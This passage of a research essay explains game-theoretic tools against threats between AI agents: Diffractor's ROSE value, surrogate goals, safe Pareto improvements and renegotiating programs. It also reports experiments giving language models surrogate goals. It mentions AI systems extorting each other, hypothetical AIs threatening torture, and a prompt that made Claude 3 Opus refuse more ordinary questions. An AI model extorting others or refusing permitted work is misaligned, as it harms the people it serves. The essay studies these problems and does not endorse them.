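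This doesn't fully answer Dai, because the players start out with their fair sets. A decision theory would have to specify where an agent should get its idea of fairness and how much it should learn about others before committing to one. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, sees no strong reason to expect advanced AI systems to converge on bargaining procedures similar enough to make their demands compatible. He calls the existing proposals for dealing with incompatible demands promising, but thinks they have problems with incentives and with making commitments credible.

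### The ROSE value

Another approach is to look for a bargaining rule under which weapons make no difference. A researcher who writes under the name Diffractor developed one in 2022, in a series of posts that Treutlein recommends for further work on ECL. Diffractor wanted to replace the CoCo (cooperative-competitive) value, a rule for games in which the players can pay each other. The CoCo value starts by giving each player half of the largest total they can produce together. It then adjusts the shares according to who would win a fight. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes this as a fight in which each side tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's.

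Suppose the players in Treutlein's example can transfer utility to each other. Their largest possible total is 8. In the fight, the target defects and the threatener punishes, so the target gets −3 and the threatener gets 2, a difference of 5. The CoCo value splits the total equally, then moves half of this difference from the target to the threatener, giving the target 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 and the threatener 6.5. If the threatener couldn't punish, they would get 4 each. A more painful punishment would gain the threatener even more, so the rule encourages everyone to develop the most harmful punishment they can.

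Diffractor began with a simpler game, in which Bob chooses an action and Alice can only pay him. Suppose one of Bob's actions gives Alice 2 and Bob 4, and the other gives Alice 9 and Bob 1. Without a payment, Bob would choose the first. Under Diffractor's rule, Alice pays him 3, or a cent more, to choose the second, which leaves her with 6 and him with 4. If Bob gets a weapon that could cost Alice any amount but wouldn't benefit him to fire, she still pays him 3, because she only has to match what he could get by pursuing his own interests.

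For this simple game, Diffractor proved that no other rule meets five conditions:

- Each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee alone.
- No available gains go to waste.
- Duplicate actions make no difference.
- Bob never loses by having more options.
- Weapons that cost nothing to fire don't change the result.

When both players can act, the rule becomes the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. It works like this:

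1. A coin toss decides which player has the initiative.
2. That player chooses an action, assuming that the other will simply do what is best for itself in response. It then pays the other just enough to maximise their total instead. It keeps the best total possible given its action, minus what the other could have got by acting selfishly.
3. The other player proposes switching to the best outcome overall. It guarantees the first player the amount from step 2 and keeps the rest.
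4. Each player's ROSE value is the average of what it gets with the initiative and without it.

In Treutlein's example, suppose the threatener has the initiative. If it cooperates, the best total is 8 and a selfish target would get 5, so the threatener can keep 3. If it defects, it can keep 7 − 3 = 4. If it punishes, the best total is −1 and a selfish target would get −3, so it can keep only 2. It therefore defects and claims 4, which leaves 4 for the target. When the target has the initiative, it can also claim 4 by defecting. The ROSE value is therefore (4, 4), exactly as it would be if the threatener couldn't punish. Compared with defecting, punishing lowers what a selfish target would get by 6, but it lowers the best total by 8.

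With more players, the rule puts them in a random order, and each claims what it adds to the group of players ahead of it. Diffractor proved that the resulting values always add up to the largest possible total and that no player gets less than it could guarantee itself alone. Small changes in payoffs cause only small changes in the values, and a player's power to destroy others' utility doesn't affect them. But these results only describe what the rule recommends, so someone with a weapon still has a reason to use it for extortion unless they expect their victims to follow the rule.

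The last result also covers only weapons that do the same damage whatever the victim does. Suppose the threatener finds a new way to defect that drops a defecting target to −3 but still gives a cooperating target its usual 2. A selfish target can now get only 2 instead of 3, while the best total is still 7. The threatener can therefore claim 5 when it has the initiative, and the ROSE value shifts to 3.5 for the target and 4.5 for the threatener. A punishment worse than −3 would gain the threatener nothing more. Diffractor's general point is that threats still benefit the threatener, but in proportion to what it takes rather than how much it could hurt the victim. Diffractor later reported a different rule that provably avoids this problem but still needs a lot of work.

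ECL faces a further difficulty because distant agents can't pay each other. To handle this, Diffractor takes a possible compromise, works out the rate at which one player's utility trades against the other's there, and uses that rate as an imaginary currency to calculate ROSE values. If the calculation leads back to the same compromise, that compromise is a ROSE point. Diffractor hasn't proved that every game has one, and some games have several.

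Treutlein's example has three such outcomes, with payoffs of (4, 4), (3, 4.5) and (4.5, 3). The threatener's power to punish affects none of them, and each gives the target at least the 3 it would get without a compromise. But the players still have to choose between the three, and a reader objected that this just gives them something new to bargain over.

Diffractor's tentative answer is to apply the same rule to the choice of ROSE point, and to repeat this as needed. Each round should give the players a better fallback, so that they soon have little left to argue about. Diffractor hasn't proved that this works. Another reader pointed out that one stubborn player could threaten to destroy everything over even a tiny remaining difference. Diffractor replied that you can at least act so that such a player doesn't gain from the threat.

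In Treutlein's example, failing to agree on a ROSE point does little harm by itself. If the target does its part of (4.5, 3) and the threatener does its part of (3, 4.5), each cooperates half the time and both average 3.5, which is less than the 4 they could have had but more than the 3 they would get without compromise. The disagreement becomes disastrous only if they have also committed to punishing anyone who asks for too much, as Kokotajlo's two AIs did, each by its own standard of fairness.

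## Surrogate goals: making carried-out threats harmless

A surrogate goal is a goal that an agent adds to its existing ones in the hope that extortionists will threaten it instead of something the agent values. The agent loses nothing if the goal fails, so a threat carried out against it should be harmless. Extortion remains as profitable as before, whereas refusing threats, or bargaining by a rule that ignores them, is meant to make it unprofitable. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post a year later.

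Baumann's post *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a hypothetical person who is threatened with death unless she hands over money. She changes her values so that she cares even more about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across than about staying alive. The extortionist now threatens to make the sphere instead. She may still pay, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, the result is a platinum sphere rather than her death.

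### Burning $100 instead

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more everyday example. Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice tells the agent that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. But Bob has told his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on hostile advertising, so she can threaten to burn the money instead.

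Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $200, the advertisements would cost him $1,000, and his agent gives in 70% of the time. If Alice always carries out her threat when the agent refuses, Bob expects to lose 0.7 × $200 + 0.3 × $1,000 = $440. If she threatens to burn the money instead, he expects to lose only 0.7 × $200 = $140. In both cases, Alice has a 70% chance of driving Bob out of the market and a 30% chance of wasting $100.

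This works only if the two threats cost Alice the same. If burning money were more expensive for her, she would go back to advertising. If it were cheaper, she would have more reason to make threats.

Bob's agent must also respond to both threats in the same way. It has to give up the market 70% of the time to prevent a fire that would do Bob no harm, because if it ignored the fire, Alice would threaten the advertisements instead.

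Finally, Alice has to know about the surrogate goal and believe it is real. Baumann points out that an agent with a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, because nobody will threaten a goal they haven't heard of. So it is easier to announce the change before making it, or to build an AI system with the goal from the start. If Alice wrongly thinks the goal is a bluff, she threatens the advertisements, and Bob is no worse off than he would have been without the surrogate goal.

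Baumann argues that a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive to extortionists. Extortionists have a reason to deter any policy that costs them money, and they would do so by harming things the agent already values. A policy of refusing all threats carries this risk, but a neutral surrogate goal doesn't, because it leaves extortionists no worse off.

Bob also doesn't have to judge who would win. If he offered Alice a fixed sum to leave him alone, he would need to estimate how much she could otherwise have extracted from him. With a surrogate goal, his agent responds as it would have anyway. Alice and Bob don't need to agree on what is fair either, which Kokotajlo's two AIs failed to do.

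But if both threats cost the same and get the same response, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to threats against the original goal. However, an extortionist who ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, then meets more refusals than Bob wanted and carries out more real threats. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes a similar adjustment in terms of cost. The agent might respond to a threat to burn $100 as it would to a threat to spend $101 on advertisements. Alice then saves a dollar by threatening to burn money, but the adjustment also makes extortion very slightly more attractive.

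A small adjustment may not be enough when Alice has private information. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) considers an extortionist who knows better than the target how carrying out each threat would affect her reputation. Suppose burning money would embarrass Alice as much as losing another $20. A $1 advantage won't change her mind. If Bob offers a $25 advantage to be safe, he also rewards every extortionist who doesn't mind the embarrassment.

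Alice might also threaten both goals at once to increase the pressure. Baumann therefore proposes a surrogate goal without an upper limit. If bigger platinum spheres are worse under that goal, an extortionist who wants more pressure can threaten a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents play that leaves no party worse off, however they would have played the original game. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the term "safe Pareto improvement" in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2022), where players have representatives play a game for them. They asked whether the players could give instructions that benefit everyone without having to estimate how the representatives would play.

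The game of Chicken shows why this is useful. If each driver expects the other to swerve, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who goes first. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, work around this disagreement with a token game. The players commit in advance to what each combination of moves will mean, then write their moves on paper.

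| Moves | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only Player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff in the token game is half the original payoff plus 2.5. The relative sizes of the gains and losses are the same, so a player with a good reason to dare in the original game has the same reason in the token game. If both players play the two games the same way, neither can lose by switching to the token game.

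The improvement comes from an extra move that Player 2 has in this version of Chicken. Player 2 can concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never do this by default, but the players can commit to it and then share the 8 through payments. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery worth −2 to each, with a 5/12 chance of the crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve.

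The argument assumes that once players have discarded moves that are always worse than some alternative, they play any two games with the same structure the same way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this assumption formally. A representative who dared more often because a crash now means a loss of only 2 would break it, and could leave somebody worse off.

If Alice threatens to burn money instead of buying advertisements, she and the agent have almost exactly the same incentives, but Bob's real loss when she carries out the threat falls from $1,000 to nothing. With DiGiovanni's adjustment, Alice also saves a little, so she and Bob are both better off however often the agent gives in.

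Oesterheld has pointed out a gap in this justification, and DiGiovanni's agenda restates the point. A safe Pareto improvement beats the agents' default play, but it may not beat every other option. Bob does better with a surrogate goal than without one, but he could also have told his agent to refuse all threats. Comparing the surrogate goal with the default doesn't show which of these two options is better.

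The players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine moves per player. Token games allowed safe improvements much more often when players could pay each other, but payments also tended to make it harder to agree on one, because the players could use them to shift the gains between themselves. ECL cooperators can't pay each other, so they would lack the most effective tool in this experiment.

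### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies whether self-interested players would choose a safe improvement when each submits a computer program that reads the other's code before acting.

In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their employers. The first slot is worth 3 to one employer and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both employers get nothing. This can occur if each assistant is so confident the other will yield that it insists on its own employer's favourite slot.

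A renegotiation program adds a fallback to the player's original plan. It first works out what would happen if both sides followed their original plans. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their original plans. For example, the assistants could still insist on different slots, but fall back on the third when they clash.

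DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to lose by adding such a fallback, provided it is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. This doesn't settle which improvement to propose, and each assistant might propose its own favourite slot. To solve this, each program lists a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program's list. A rule fixed in advance then picks an efficient outcome from those on both lists.

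With this procedure, and a similar assumption about punishment, players can guarantee themselves at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome, which is 1 each in the meeting example. This works because a player can safely offer a fallback that gives the other side no more than it would get by conceding completely. The other side then gains nothing by holding out for the fallback.

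The guarantee would make a large difference in Treutlein's threat example, where the lowest payoff either player gets in an efficient outcome is 2. Both players would get at least 2 with renegotiation, whereas without it a refused demand ends in punishment, which leaves the target with −3 and the threatener with 2. The guaranteed 2 is still less than the 3 the target would get if nobody made a threat, and DiGiovanni and colleagues show that the guarantee can't be any higher in general.

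The result assumes that players know each other's payoffs, can read each other's code exactly and choose their programs independently. DiGiovanni's agenda gives two reasons to doubt the assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation. Other agents might bargain harder against anyone who renegotiates, without looking at the program's details. The published procedure also offers its fallback too freely, which gives an aggressive opponent little to lose. DiGiovanni expects the second problem to be easy to fix but hasn't confirmed this.

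Moral hazard is another problem. If you know that a failed negotiation will no longer lead to disaster, you may demand more. Suppose you would demand 50% of a resource if you knew from the start that the other side wouldn't agree to a safe improvement. Because it might agree, you demand 60%, and you keep that demand whether or not it does. The other side loses nothing by agreeing at the last moment, but the prospect of a less harmful conflict has already raised your demand. Researchers haven't settled whether agents should refuse to take part in such cases.

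Surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other commitments about bargaining. An agent that already has a surrogate goal takes threats against that goal seriously, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. An agent has less reason for restraint if it sets its demands first, expecting a surrogate goal to make carried-out threats harmless.

Safe Pareto improvements are now one of the two main research subjects at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), along with the personas of language models. DiGiovanni's agenda includes planned tests of whether current AI models recommend commitments that would rule out such improvements later. Developers could also rule them out by accident, for example by banning an AI system from changing its values without human approval as a precaution. If a war between AIs then killed all the humans, the system could never adopt a surrogate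 goal. According to CLR's *Research* page, the organisation has since drawn up plans for 2027.

### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a language model can treat a harmless threat as seriously as a real one. They had GPT-4 generate 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. Each scenario contains a real threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours about him. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead.

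The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made equal responses trivial, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The researchers first had to correct both tendencies with prompts, so the results don't show how the models would respond to extortion by default.

They compared three main ways of adding the surrogate goal:

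- **A simple prompt** explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trained the model further on examples, so that it answered threats to burn money as it would answer real threats. Most of these tests used 69 scenarios for training and kept 32 for testing.
- **The three-step method** asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and respond to the rewritten version. Each step took place in a fresh context, so the model didn't know in the last step that the original threat was harmless.

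The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024 and ran the other methods on models of the same era, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so all the figures describe old systems.

Fine-tuning produced the closest match between responses to real and surrogate threats. The three-step method did almost as well, and the simple prompt did much worse. The researchers measured error as the mean squared difference in the probability of giving in, so an error of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, which left only 55 usable scenarios for its three-step test.

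A surrogate goal shouldn't affect behaviour when nobody is making a threat. To check this, the researchers created another 1,216 scenarios in which the model could stop money from burning but no threat was involved, such as when a bush fire was approaching a house full of cash. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when models reasoned in writing and by more than 10 when they didn't. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points.

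The simple prompt also made Claude 3 Opus score much lower on standard tests of ability, mainly because it refused more questions, though GPT-4's scores didn't drop. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these scores. The researchers favour the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects overall.

These tests cover only how the target responds. Each scenario fixed the threat in advance, so the results don't show whether a real extortionist would switch to burning money. The target's only options were to give in or refuse. If it could also answer hostile advertisements with a positive campaign, it would be unclear what the equivalent response to burning money should be.

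### Would it work on a distant extortionist?

Research on surrogate goals mostly concerns agents who can deal with each other directly, so applying it to acausal threats requires some inference. An extortionist that models its target in detail could probably see the surrogate goal. Baumann expects that advanced AI systems might verify each other's goals by running faithful simulations, and a distant agent could in principle do the same. He also notes that an updateless agent could adopt a policy of taking threats against the surrogate goal seriously without changing its values, if that policy were best by those values.

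An extortionist with a cruder model might know only that its target hates suffering and often gives in. It would then threaten to cause suffering, and the surrogate goal couldn't deflect the threat. Even a well-informed extortionist will choose whichever threat is easiest for it, and a distant target has little idea what is easy where the extortionist lives. Platinum might be plentiful there or almost impossible to find. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate goal that becomes easier or harder to threaten along with the original one, but this is difficult when the extortionist's technology and circumstances are unknown.

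Surrogate goals are harder to use when a threat has many potential victims. Baumann imagines a family whose members all want Alice to live but have each adopted a different surrogate goal. A threat to kill Alice puts pressure on all of them at once, while a threat against one surrogate goal affects only one person. Similarly, a distant extortionist could threaten countless civilisations that hate suffering by threatening to cause suffering in its own region. To deflect the threat, those civilisations would need to settle on the same surrogate goal without communicating. ECL gives similar agents some reason to expect each other to look for a common goal, but similar reasoning may not lead them all to the same arbitrary one.

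A surrogate goal would not have saved the civilisation in the paperclip story either. The civilisation gave in, so the AI never had to torture anyone. If the AI had threatened to make platinum spheres instead, a civilisation that took this threat as seriously as torture would still have agreed to die out.

To reduce such losses, an agent would have to combine a surrogate goal with some policy of refusal. Baumann recommends adopting the surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for refusing falls on it. In Treutlein's example, the target that accepted the unfair demand with probability 8/11 averaged only 1 because of the punishment. If the threatener instead directs the punishment at a surrogate goal, at the same cost to itself, and the target keeps the 3 it would get if both defected, the target's average rises to about 2.6 (8/11 × 2.5 + 3/11 × 3), slightly better than always giving in.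 The threatener still averages 4, so it gains no more from the unfair demand than it would from a fair agreement.
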